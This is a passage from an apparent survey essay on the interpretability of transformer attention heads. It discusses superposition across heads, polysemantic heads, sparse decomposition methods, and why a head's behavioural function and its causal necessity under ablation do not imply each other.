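- 0 earlier, now 2: predict 5

A head that simply attends back to 0 can't follow both rules, because it writes the same vector whether the current token is 1 or 2. When there were more such rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers interpreted this as superposition.

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that two heads can follow a large number of these rules perfectly. Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts as if token 0 had occurred. Head 1 attends to token 0 if it is present and then writes nothing. If token 0 is missing, head 1 attends to the current token and cancels head 0's output. The table uses an illustrative logit of 5.

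| Current token is 1 | Head 0 adds to the logit of 4 | Head 1 adds to the logit of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 occurred earlier | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| 0 did not occur | +5 | −5 | 0 |

Together the heads compute a single conditional, and the number of rules hardly matters. The researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right description, because they had counted each skip-trigram as a separate computation when the model didn't have to implement them separately. They added that the work isn't divided this neatly in trained models, where each head handles a subset of the rules.

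Head 1 is also a small example of the problem with Balogh's heads. Judging by its attention, it detects whether 0 has occurred. Replacing its output with zero changes nothing when 0 has occurred, because the output was already zero. When 0 is absent, the replacement makes the model wrongly predict 4. So a head can attend like a membership test and yet be necessary only for inputs where the answer is no. This doesn't require a second behaviour, because what the head does on those inputs is part of the same computation.

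A later toy model, OV-coherent, was meant to produce superposition in a different way. Each input contained two signal tokens from 1 to 4 and ended in 0, and the model had to output a different answer for each of the ten possible pairs. What a head should copy from one signal token therefore depended on the other. Each of the model's two heads learned to attend to whichever signal token in the input it ranked higher. From highest to lowest, one head's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1 and the other's was 1, 4, 3, 2.

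Suppose the input contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which implies that there is no 2, so it supports the pairs (3,3), (3,4) and (1,3). The second head attends to 4, which implies that there is no 1, so it supports (4,4), (3,4) and (2,4). Only the correct pair, (3,4), gets support from both heads.

This is an elegant way to share a computation, but the task doesn't require more computations than heads. One head with at least four dimensions could solve it by attending equally to both signal tokens and letting each token support every pair that contains it. When the tokens are 3 and 4, the pair (3,4) gets support from both, while (1,3) gets support from only one. Pairs of identical tokens need a larger weight. At 1.5 times the normal support, (3,3) loses when the tokens are 3 and 4 and wins when they are 3 and 3. Counting the ten possible answers is therefore no better a way to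 count the model's computations than counting skip-trigrams was.

The clearest toy example of superposition appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), from January of that year. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated data with five attention units, each with its own attention pattern $A^k$ and OV circuit $M^k$, and trained a model to reproduce the result with only two heads. The model learned a $2 \times 5$ matrix $P$ that mixes the five attention patterns into two, and used the same matrix to mix the OV circuits. Multiplying this out, the sum of the two heads' outputs at position $i$ is

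$$\sum_{k,l} (P^\top P)_{kl} \sum_j A^k_{ij}\, M^l x_j$$

followed by a ReLU. The terms with $k = l$ are the five units that the model is supposed to reproduce. The others are interference, in which information moves along one unit's attention pattern but through another unit's OV circuit. The off-diagonal entries of $P^\top P$ set its size, just as those of $W^\top W$ do in the toy models of features, and Anthropic found that the learned arrangement strongly resembled the ones in those models.

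Superposition tended to appear only when the OV circuits were sparse. Judging by the formula, this is because an $M^l$ that reads only a small part of what is in the residual stream usually transmits little from a position that a different unit selected, which keeps the interference small.

The experiment gave the model randomly generated attention patterns, which the model only had to mix. A real head, however, must produce its pattern with a QK circuit and a softmax. The experiment therefore shows that five units can fit into two heads once suitable patterns are available, but not that a transformer can learn to form those patterns.

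### Polysemantic heads in trained models

There is fairly strong evidence that single heads in trained models have several behaviours. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, the survey of output features in GPT-2 small described earlier, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the top ten features were all closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads. They estimate that the other 90% or so perform at least two different tasks.

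The top SAE features of one of these heads, L10H2, suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps complete web addresses. To check this without SAEs, the researchers built a dataset for each task and removed the heads in layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, removing L10H2 increased the loss more than removing any other head in the layer. This confirms that the head matters for two tasks that have little in common, but removing a head with a widely used output could give the same result. Only the SAE features suggest that L10H2 behaves differently on the two tasks.

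The 90% figure is less certain, because someone has to decide which features are related. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how difficult this can be. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that picks out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, the same head was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogues between two speakers, with entirely different features, which makes it look polysemantic.

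But the OV circuit did the same thing each time, copying content from the position the head attended to. The features that the head looked for at earlier positions all marked content relevant to what came next. These features were almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general behaviour, though they aren't fully convinced. A survey based only on finding similar-looking features might well have counted several.

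Another head in the same model is a much clearer case of polysemanticity. Researchers had first studied it because it measures the width of a line of text, which it does by attending from one newline to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found two further behaviours:

- In years, which the tokenizer splits in two, it attends from the second part to the first, as from "776" to "1" in 1776.
- In long words, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

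Luger and colleagues then took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, while the answer-selection head's activations formed one continuous cloud. They use this analysis to suggest hypotheses rather than to test them, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that determine attention.

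Even a well-separated behaviour can have unexpected limits. The head could in principle connect the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999, and neither its attention patterns nor the feature terms for individual examples showed a narrower range. But when the researchers tested every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

The functions of a third head were harder to separate. The researchers generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was actually foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear, and some examples had nothing to do with places. The researchers think they isolated only part of what the head does with places. As in the bracket example, the 98% result is accurate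 for the sentences tested but is a poor summary of what the head does.

### Units spread over several heads

The evidence for units spread over several heads comes mainly from replacing an attention layer with a larger, sparser one. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, in which the replacement layer has thousands of heads. Each head can write in only one direction, and only a few are active at each token. He, Wang and colleagues trained these layers on 800 million tokens per model to reproduce the original layers' outputs.

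| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits per layer in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |

Many of the resulting units perform narrow versions of known behaviours, such as induction for last names, or copy suppression, in which a head lowers the probability of a word it attends to. In Llama-3.1-8B, some units fetch the numbers in a sum. For "36+62=", one unit responds when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

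He and colleagues then measured how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributes to each unit, and counted how many heads are needed to account for more than 90% of the total contribution.

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

By this count, about half of the units are spread over more than one head, but the paper's main text cites the same analysis and gives the share as about 25%. The lower figure would be correct for units that need three or more heads. Both figures depend on the 90% threshold. A unit that gets 88% of its contribution from one head and 12% from another counts as spread over two, although most people would say it belongs to the first.

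A unit can also be spread over two heads because both do the same thing. In Pythia-160M, one Lorsa unit performs induction for the word "you", with almost equal contributions from two induction heads, L5H0 and L5H7. Each head may contain only part of the operation, or each may perform all of it and the unit may be their sum. The second possibility wouldn't require superposition.

Heads that look like duplicates can still differ, as Kissane and colleagues found for two induction heads in GPT-2 small. L5H5 performs induction after a single repeated token, while L5H1 mostly does so only after at least two. When they edited real examples with a longer repeat so that only one token matched, L5H1's average attention to the token that induction would pick fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43. We would therefore have to compare L5H0 and L5H7 on many kinds of repeat before calling them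 redundant.

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tested the need for several heads more directly. They trained a replacement with 100,000 features for one layer of an 18-layer transformer. Each feature moves between positions along its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. A version that restricted every feature to a single head usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features also looked worse, more often attending between tokens that seemed unrelated.

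The restricted version was bound to lose something because it has less freedom, but the size of the loss suggests that individual heads are often the wrong units. Jermyn and colleagues call the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and ask readers to treat it as preliminary. The result doesn't establish whether there are more units than heads, since twelve units spread over twelve heads would also be hard to describe one head at a time.

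They also found signs that units extend across layers. An SAE trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads, needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. If this is common, methods that replace one layer at a time, including Lorsa, will split some units.

### Whether sparse methods find units or create them

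All of these methods are trained to produce a sparse description, so they might produce one even if the model isn't made of sparse units. Anthropic's researchers raised this worry in the May 2023 update. Their sparse descriptions of activations often suggested simple hypotheses, but they had no convincing evidence that the descriptions were more than a "convenient lens". In January 2024 they still considered it an open question whether features are real or just a useful abstraction.

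It would help if the data indicated how many units there are. In artificial data with a known number of features, Anthropic found that a measure combining accuracy with description length has a visible turning point at the correct number. They later looked for a similar bend in the reconstruction error for small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and found none. In Lorsa, too, researchers choose the number of units. For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues used about 6,000 per layer, most of which were inactive. A different number might have changed both the units and the share of them spread over several heads.

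For the skip-trigram task, *Gated Attention Blocks* describes a sparse replacement for attention that assigns each skip-trigram to a single head. However, two heads can follow all the skip-trigram rules with one conditional, so a sparse replacement can return one unit per rule even when the model computes something simpler.

There are several replies. One is to use the sparse description only to form a hypothesis and then test it by other means. Kissane and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John task, where Wang and colleagues had not worked out exactly what position information the heads pass on. The SAE features suggested that it was whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and". To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences:

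| Change to the sentence | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions | 93% |
| "and" replaced by "alongside" | 43% |

Performance here is the difference between the logits of the two names, measured relative to setting the layers' outputs to zero. Changing almost everything except the order around "and" had little effect, but changing that one word had a large effect. The test didn't use an SAE, so an SAE can't have created this result. The result is strong evidence for the particular features involved, but not for the thousands that nobody has tested this way.

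Another reply is that the method doesn't always find a sparse description. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports a toy model whose attention splits into a few terms when the relevant features are present in the input, but not when they are absent, even late in training. In Pythia, attention generally becomes sparser during training, at least for the heads and token pairs that earlier work had linked to the Mary-and-John task. If the method created sparsity by itself, we'd expect as much of it at the start of training. But these heads were chosen for their known role, so the result may not hold for other heads.

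Attempts to describe attention scores sparsely have also sometimes failed. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce a head's attention pattern from pairs of features, each comparing one direction at the current position with one at the earlier position, as the bracket term does, but they couldn't get an accurate match with few active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't help. Reducing the QK dimension of Lorsa's heads below that of the original heads also made its reconstructions much worse. These results count against the idea that the methods can always find simple units. They also mean that a head with two tidy terms is a simplification, and that many real units probably need several dimensions to determine where to attend.

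Newer work allows for a head taking part in several computations. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes a method that estimates how many dimensions each feature takes up in a head's queries and keys, and which ones. The researchers trained their own attention heads and checked the method by intervening on the dimensions it identified in them. They also used these heads to study how superposition limits the method.

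Together, the replies make it hard to dismiss the units as artefacts, but they don't establish how many units a layer has or where their boundaries lie. The claim that some heads have several behaviours is much weaker and doesn't require knowing either. Luger and colleagues propose testing this claim more directly for the line-width head by splitting it into separate heads with one behaviour each and checking whether together they reproduce the original.

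## Why function and causal necessity do not imply each other

We could list everything a head does and still not know how much the model relies on it. If ablating the head damages the model, we still have to find out which of the head's behaviours the model was relying on. Part of the confusion comes from the word "function", which philosophers have understood in at least three ways.

### Three senses of function

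The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. It does both reliably, but we'd normally say its function is to pump and the sound is a by-product.

The heart regularly makes a sound as it pumps, but a regular behaviour isn't necessarily a function. Robert Cummins, in "Functional Analysis" (1975), identified a part's function with what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Pumping, unlike the sound, helps to explain how oxygen reaches the body's tissues. A part's function therefore depends on which capacity we want to explain. The sound does have a function relative to a doctor's capacity to find a leaking valve with a stethoscope, because it helps to explain that capacity. Under Larry Wright's stricter account in "Functions" (1973), the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because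 the sound is useful to doctors, so the sound isn't a function of the heart on this account.

| Sense of function | Does the heart's sound qualify? | The claim about a head that attends to earlier copies | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular behaviour | Yes | It attends this way on stated inputs | Attention weights |
| Contribution to a capacity | Only for capacities such as diagnosis by ear | Its output helps the model do something, through stated later components | Interventions on the output and on the components that read it |
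| Selected effect | No | It attends this way because doing so lowered the loss in training | Training checkpoints or retraining |

A head's behavioural function is what it regularly does, and its causal role is what it contributes to a capacity. Balogh's attention data support a claim about behavioural function. Balogh also suggests using the heads much as a doctor uses a stethoscope. If a head responds strongly even though the current token has not occurred before, an observer could treat this as a warning of a hallucination. Balogh doesn't test the idea, but if it worked, the attention pattern would be useful to the observer even if no later layer used it.

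It is harder to say whether attending to earlier copies is a selected effect. Training produced the pattern, but that isn't enough, because evolution also produced the heart's sound, which wasn't selected for. Training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, so an effect that lowered the loss is part of the reason the weights have their present values. This comes close to Wright's condition. But a head uses the same weights for many inputs, so an update that improves one behaviour can also change others that don't lower the loss. We'd have to know which behaviour the updates were improving, and the finished model contains no record of that.

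### Necessity and sufficiency as measured quantities

Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and $M(x \mid h \leftarrow r(x))$ its output when we replace the output of head $h$ with $r(x)$. Suppose that a task $T$ has correct answers $y_T(x)$, that the inputs come from a distribution $D$, and that the metric $m$ is higher when the model does better. The necessity of the head is then

$$N_{T,D,r,m}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,m\big(M(x),\,y_T(x)\big) - m\big(M(x \mid h \leftarrow r(x)),\,y_T(x)\big)\Big]$$

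The claim that a head is necessary is incomplete until we specify the task, the inputs, the replacement and the metric, because the same head can have a large $N$ for one choice of these and a zero or negative $N$ for another.

Negative values of $N$ do occur. In GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John task, name mover heads attend to the correct name and raise its logit. Wang and colleagues found two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that attend to the correct name but lower its logit. When they removed these two heads' direct effect on the logits, the model preferred the correct name more strongly. They speculate that the heads help the model hedge, to avoid a very high loss when its first guess is wrong. If so, the two heads could have a negative $N$ on this task and a positive $N$ for average loss on ordinary text.

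The metric can also rise while the model gets worse. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. Removing most heads other than the induction heads appeared to increase this score. Their explanation is that the model can predict some tokens either from context or by ordinary means, so context makes more of a difference when an ablation damages ordinary prediction. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and an ablation raises these to 3.6 and 3.0. The model is worse at both positions, but its in-context learning score has risen from 0.4 to 0.6.

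Sufficiency needs an input on which the model lacks the behaviour. Let $b(x)$ be such an altered input and $a(x)$ the activation we supply to the head. Then

$$S_{T,D,b,a,m}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,m\big(M(b(x) \mid h \leftarrow a(x)),\,y_T(x)\big) - m\big(M(b(x)),\,y_T(x)\big)\Big]$$

The head is fully sufficient under these conditions if $S$ closes the whole gap between performance on $b(x)$ and on $x$. We can also create this gap by ablating other components, in which case $b$ specifies which ones.

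The function-vector score is a published measure of this form. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) applied it to twelve models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* Each prompt contains ten examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new case. The altered prompt shuffles the answers, so the examples no longer show what the task is. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they set one head's output to its average over intact prompts for the task and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. Heads with high scores are called function-vector heads. Adding up the average outputs of the top 2% of these heads and inserting the sum while the model processed shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia-2.8B.

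### Two heads that feed an OR

In the simplest case of function without necessity, two heads, A and B, both detect repeats, and a later component responds if either head signals one (OR). We can compare this component with one that responds only if both heads signal a repeat (AND) and with one that adds the two signals. Performance is 1 when the response to a repeat is fully correct and 0 when there is no response.

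| | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with both heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Performance with A only, or with B only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Performance with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing A, or from removing B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a model combines two heads with an OR, either head is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary. Someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither contributes to detecting repeats, although together they do all of the detection. With an AND, both heads are necessary and neither is sufficient on its own.

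The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives a head the average of what it adds over all the orders in which we could put the heads back. If $v$ is the performance with a given set of heads, head A's value is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big]$$

For the OR, this is $\tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5$. The Shapley value is therefore positive for both heads, even though removing either one alone has no effect. But it is also 0.5 for the AND and for the sum, so we can't use it to distinguish heads that are substitutes from heads that depend on each other. For that we need to compare the single and joint ablations. If removing both heads does more damage than the two single removals added together, the heads can stand in for each other. If it does less, they probably depend on each other.

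Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from philosophy to make the same point about interpretability in general. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If a cause is defined as something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break. Mueller argues that redundancy is common in neural networks, so methods that ablate components one at a time will systematically miss some causes. As a partial remedy, he recommends switching a component on where it is normally inactive as well as ablating it where it is active. In the OR model, this would reveal both heads as causes, because giving either one its "repeat" output at a word that has not occurred before would trigger the response.

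Mueller concedes that nobody has yet shown exact overdetermination in a large language model, where the contributions of several components usually add up. But whether contributions look additive depends on the metric. Suppose the log-odds of the correct token are −2 without heads A and B, and each head adds 4. The contributions are additive in log-odds, but if the metric is whether the correct token is more likely than not, either head is sufficient and removing only one changes nothing.

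| | Both heads | One head | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| Probability | 99.8% | 88.1% | 11.9% |

Removing one head lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 4 and its probability by 12 percentage points. Removing both lowers the log-odds by 8 and the probability by 88 points. A study that measured accuracy could therefore find the two heads almost redundant, while a study that measured logits would find no redundancy, because the heads' effects on the log-odds add.

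### Backup heads and self-repair

GPT-2 small has substitute heads that do little until the original heads are removed. Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads, expecting the model to fail at the Mary-and-John task, but the logit difference between the two names dropped by only 5%. Other heads had started to write the correct name. Of the eight with the largest effect, four had closely resembled name movers before the removal, two had attended equally to both names and copied them, and two had favoured the repeated name.

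Mueller classifies such backup heads as a case of preemption, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's would have broken a moment later. He says that simple ablations would find the first cause but not the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates partially, because full compensation leaves the final output unchanged and the ablation misses both causes. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by measuring their direct effects on the logits, which a backup can't mask.

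*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applies this distinction to a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original activation. The total effect also includes the responses of later components. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the damage could have spread through later components and made it larger.

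In an experiment on 1,209 factual prompts, researchers compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the effect of removing that layer. They removed one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. Later components compensated most when a middle layer was removed, restoring about 70% of the reduction in the logit. If a layer directly contributed 1.0 to the logit, removing it would therefore lower the final logit by only about 0.3.

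Only some of this repair comes from components that take over the removed layer's function. In the illustrative cases, one later attention layer contributed more after the removal. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less once the layer supporting that token was gone. This weaker suppression accounted for almost all of the response at layer 23 of 32. Calling it a backup would be misleading, since those MLPs never perform the removed layer's function.

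Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be required, although it may still have encouraged backups in GPT-2. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to single heads on ordinary text and found that repair was incomplete and varied widely between prompts.

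Wang and colleagues also looked for redundancy that they had missed. They called a proposed circuit complete if it and the full model still perform alike after losing the same set of heads $K$. With $F$ for the average logit difference, $C$ for the circuit and $M$ for the model, the incompleteness is

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

If the model $M$ has two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task, and the researchers have found only one, $C$, then removing that circuit's heads leaves $C$ with nothing while $M$ still works. The incompleteness of the 26-head circuit, meaning the gap in logit difference between $C$ and $M$ after the same heads are removed from both, was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when a search chose heads one by one to maximise the gap, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference.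 The usual checks had therefore missed many of the components the model uses for one narrow task.

### Removing induction heads in five models

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the Wang who led the Mary-and-John study) jointly ablated heads whose behavioural function is not in dispute. The study used only the weights to score how well the directions each head writes match the directions later heads read. Grouping GPT-2 small's heads by these scores produced five communities. The five heads that attended most strongly in the induction pattern were all in one community of 30 heads.

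The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by the same block again. GPT-2 small's average loss was 12.40 nats lower on the second block, where it could copy. Wang replaced the outputs of various sets of heads with their averages and measured how much of this gain disappeared.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Gain destroyed | Matched random heads (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% |
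| L4H11, a previous-token head | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| L4H11 and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Wang reads the fact that these numbers don't add up as a sign of redundancy. For L4H11 and the other 24 heads, this seems right. Removing them separately destroys 1.9% and 13.5%, a total of 15.4%, but removing them together destroys 72.9%. This is the OR pattern. A likely explanation is that L4H11 is one of several heads that tell the induction heads which token came before. With the five induction heads left in place, and the 24 treated as a single unit, L4H11's Shapley value is

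$$\tfrac12(1.9) + \tfrac12(72.9 - 13.5) \approx 31\%$$

or about 16 times what its single ablation suggests. The result for the 24 heads on their own is less secure, since one of the five random sets used for comparison destroyed 36.1%.

The five induction heads and the other 25, however, show the opposite pattern. Separately they destroy 60.8% and 72.9%, which adds up to 133.7%, but together they destroy only 94.7%. This is closer to an AND, as we'd expect if the induction heads depend on information from the other 25. One community can therefore contain both heads that substitute for each other and heads that work together.

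The next table repeats the main comparison for other models.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | Pythia-160M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the community | 30 of 144 | 47 of 384 | 184 of 720 | 25 of 144 | 443 of 1,024 |
| Five top induction heads removed | 60.8% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 60.0% | 41.3% |
| Community without those heads | 72.9% | 75.4% | 102.0% | 92.1% | 96.9% |
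| Whole community | 94.7% | 93.4% | 108.5% | 86.2% | 97.1% |
| Random heads from outside it, same number | 2.4% | 2.0% | 23.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |

(Values above 100% mean that the second block became harder to predict than the first. In the last three models, one or two of the five induction heads lie outside the community. In a sixth model, GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads destroyed most of the gain, and Wang doesn't count it as evidence.)

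GPT-2 medium is the clearest case of function without necessity in these data. Its five strongest induction heads attend exactly as induction requires on text where induction helps, yet removing them raises the loss on the second block only from 0.20 to 0.62. In GPT-2 small, the same ablation raises it from 0.21 to 7.65. GPT-2 medium may have more induction heads to spare, since five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, but they are an even smaller share of Pythia-2.8B, where removing them destroys 41.3%. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining heads in GPT-2 medium were already performing induction or changed their behaviour after the ablation.

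### Dependence along a chain

A head can also fail to be necessary without any redundancy, because each step in a causal chain can depend on the one before it without the last step depending on the first. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking. But the survival didn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

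McGrath and colleagues' toy model of erasure has the same structure. Suppose a head writes $x$ in some direction, and a later MLP reads $x$ and writes $-x$. The total is

$$y = x + f(x), \qquad f(x) = -x$$

If $x = 2$, the MLP writes −2 and $y = 0$. Removing the head makes both terms zero, so $y$ is still 0. Removing only the MLP makes $y = 2$. The MLP's output depends on the head and the model's output depends on the MLP, but the model's output doesn't depend on the head.

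If B depends on A and C depends on B, then C is certain to depend on A when every path from A to C runs through B and A can by itself bring about every value of B. Mueller thinks single heads and neurons will rarely meet these conditions, since many components feed into each later one and many paths go around it. We therefore should not assume that a head matters for the output just because it matters for another head that does.

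Requiring an effect on the output can also lead researchers to leave out components that have a function. Earlier work on how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists had found an important feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number. The published circuit didn't show where this feature came from, because the method ignored components that affected the feature but had little effect on the output. Mueller ran the same method with the feature's activation as the target. He found features for particular numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2. On Cummins's account these features have a function, since they help to explain how the model recognises that a list is counting up. Mueller also found features for numbers inside citations, which may only reflect the texts he used, so dropping the requirement can also let in features that don't contribute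 to the behaviour.

### Necessary for a different reason

Conversely, showing that a head is necessary for a task doesn't show that the task uses the function the head is named for, because an ablation removes everything the head writes. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an induction head in GPT-2 small attends from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Making "went" more likely to come next, as the head's name suggests it would, doesn't help the model produce "Mary" five words later. But Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads do help, because later heads read the position of the first "John" from their output and use it to steer the name movers away from "John". A researcher who ablated the induction heads and saw performance fall could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the task depends on copying what followed an earlier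 name.

Yin and Steinhardt found the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Earlier studies had removed induction heads, seen models get worse at learning tasks from examples, and credited the induction heads with this ability. Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations gave the same result. In twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they removed 1% to 20% of the heads, starting with those that attended most strongly in the induction pattern. Accuracy on 19 tasks fell more than when they removed random heads.

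Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap in their behaviour. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both measures, but the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top 10% or 20% of induction heads therefore removes many function-vector heads as well. When the researchers kept the top 2% of function-vector heads and removed other induction heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as after random removals. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still seriously reduced performance.

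The heads in the first experiment were therefore necessary as a group, but much of the damage from removing them came from losing something other than induction. This doesn't show that induction contributes nothing, because the spared heads have fairly high induction scores themselves and may still perform enough induction for the tasks. If induction heads can substitute for one another, as in GPT-2 medium, removing some of them would have little effect whether or not the tasks depend on induction.

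The comparison also somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose the induction heads by their attention patterns on random tokens, and the function-vector heads by how much their outputs improve answers on tasks like the test tasks. They kept the selection and test tasks separate, which rules out the crudest form of circularity. But it is still unsurprising that heads selected for a causal effect matter more than heads selected for an attention pattern.

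The ranking also depends on the metric. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger. Researchers had called both metrics "in-context learning", which explains much of the disagreement about which heads produce it.

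### Selectivity as a guide to importance

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues found that how strongly a unit in an image classifier preferred one class of image was a poor predictor of how much removing the unit reduced the network's performance. This result calls into question the assumption, which researchers often make, that a highly selective component is an important one.

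These were single units in vision networks. The result may mean that selective units are unimportant, or that ablation understates their importance. McGrath and colleagues favour caution because they think more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. On this view, we can conclude little from a small total effect unless we also check how later layers responded.

Another example is L3H0 in GPT-2 small. It is about as selective as L1H11, but when Balogh replaced the head's output with its average, perplexity fell by 0.2% on sentences with a repeat and by 0.5% on sentences without one. Replacing the output of L0H1, the most selective candidate head, had the largest effect, raising perplexity by 3.8% and 5.6% respectively.

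The small effect of ablating L3H0 doesn't favour calling it a general prefix-attention head over calling it a repeat detector. Balogh takes the effect as support for relabelling it a general prefix-attention head, on the grounds that other heads already supply the information it provides. But that redundancy could hide a repeat detector equally well. L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11 also attend to earlier copies, so L3H0 might be one of several heads feeding an OR, in which case ablating it alone would have little effect.

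L3H0 also affects at least one task. Wang and colleagues altered only what each head passes directly to the heads that steer the name movers, and L3H0 was one of four heads they identified this way. Altering this for L3H0 clearly reduced the preference for the correct name, although the head has almost no effect on average perplexity over Balogh's sentences. Both results are values of $N$-like quantities for the same head, but they use different inputs, replacements, metrics and routes.

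### Whether an idle behaviour is a function

One might object that we have made it too easy for a head to have a function. If a head's attention pattern makes no difference to the rest of the model under any intervention, it seems as incidental as the sound a heart makes, and calling it a function would be misleading.

The objection is correct about causal roles. A behaviour that nothing uses contributes to no capacity of the model, and attention data alone can't rule that out. But the objection doesn't show that function implies necessity as researchers usually measure it, because it requires an effect under some intervention, while a typical ablation study tries only one. The heads that feed an OR pass this test, because removing both of them has an effect, and so does activating either one on the wrong input. GPT-2 medium's induction heads may well pass it too.

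The test is also impossible to complete, because for any head in GPT-2 small there are $2^{143}$, or about $10^{43}$, sets of other heads that we could remove along with it, even before we consider different inputs and replacement values. Wang and colleagues removed heads at random and found almost nothing wrong with their circuit, but a targeted search then found a large gap. How much we learn from failing to find an effect therefore depends on how thorough the search was.

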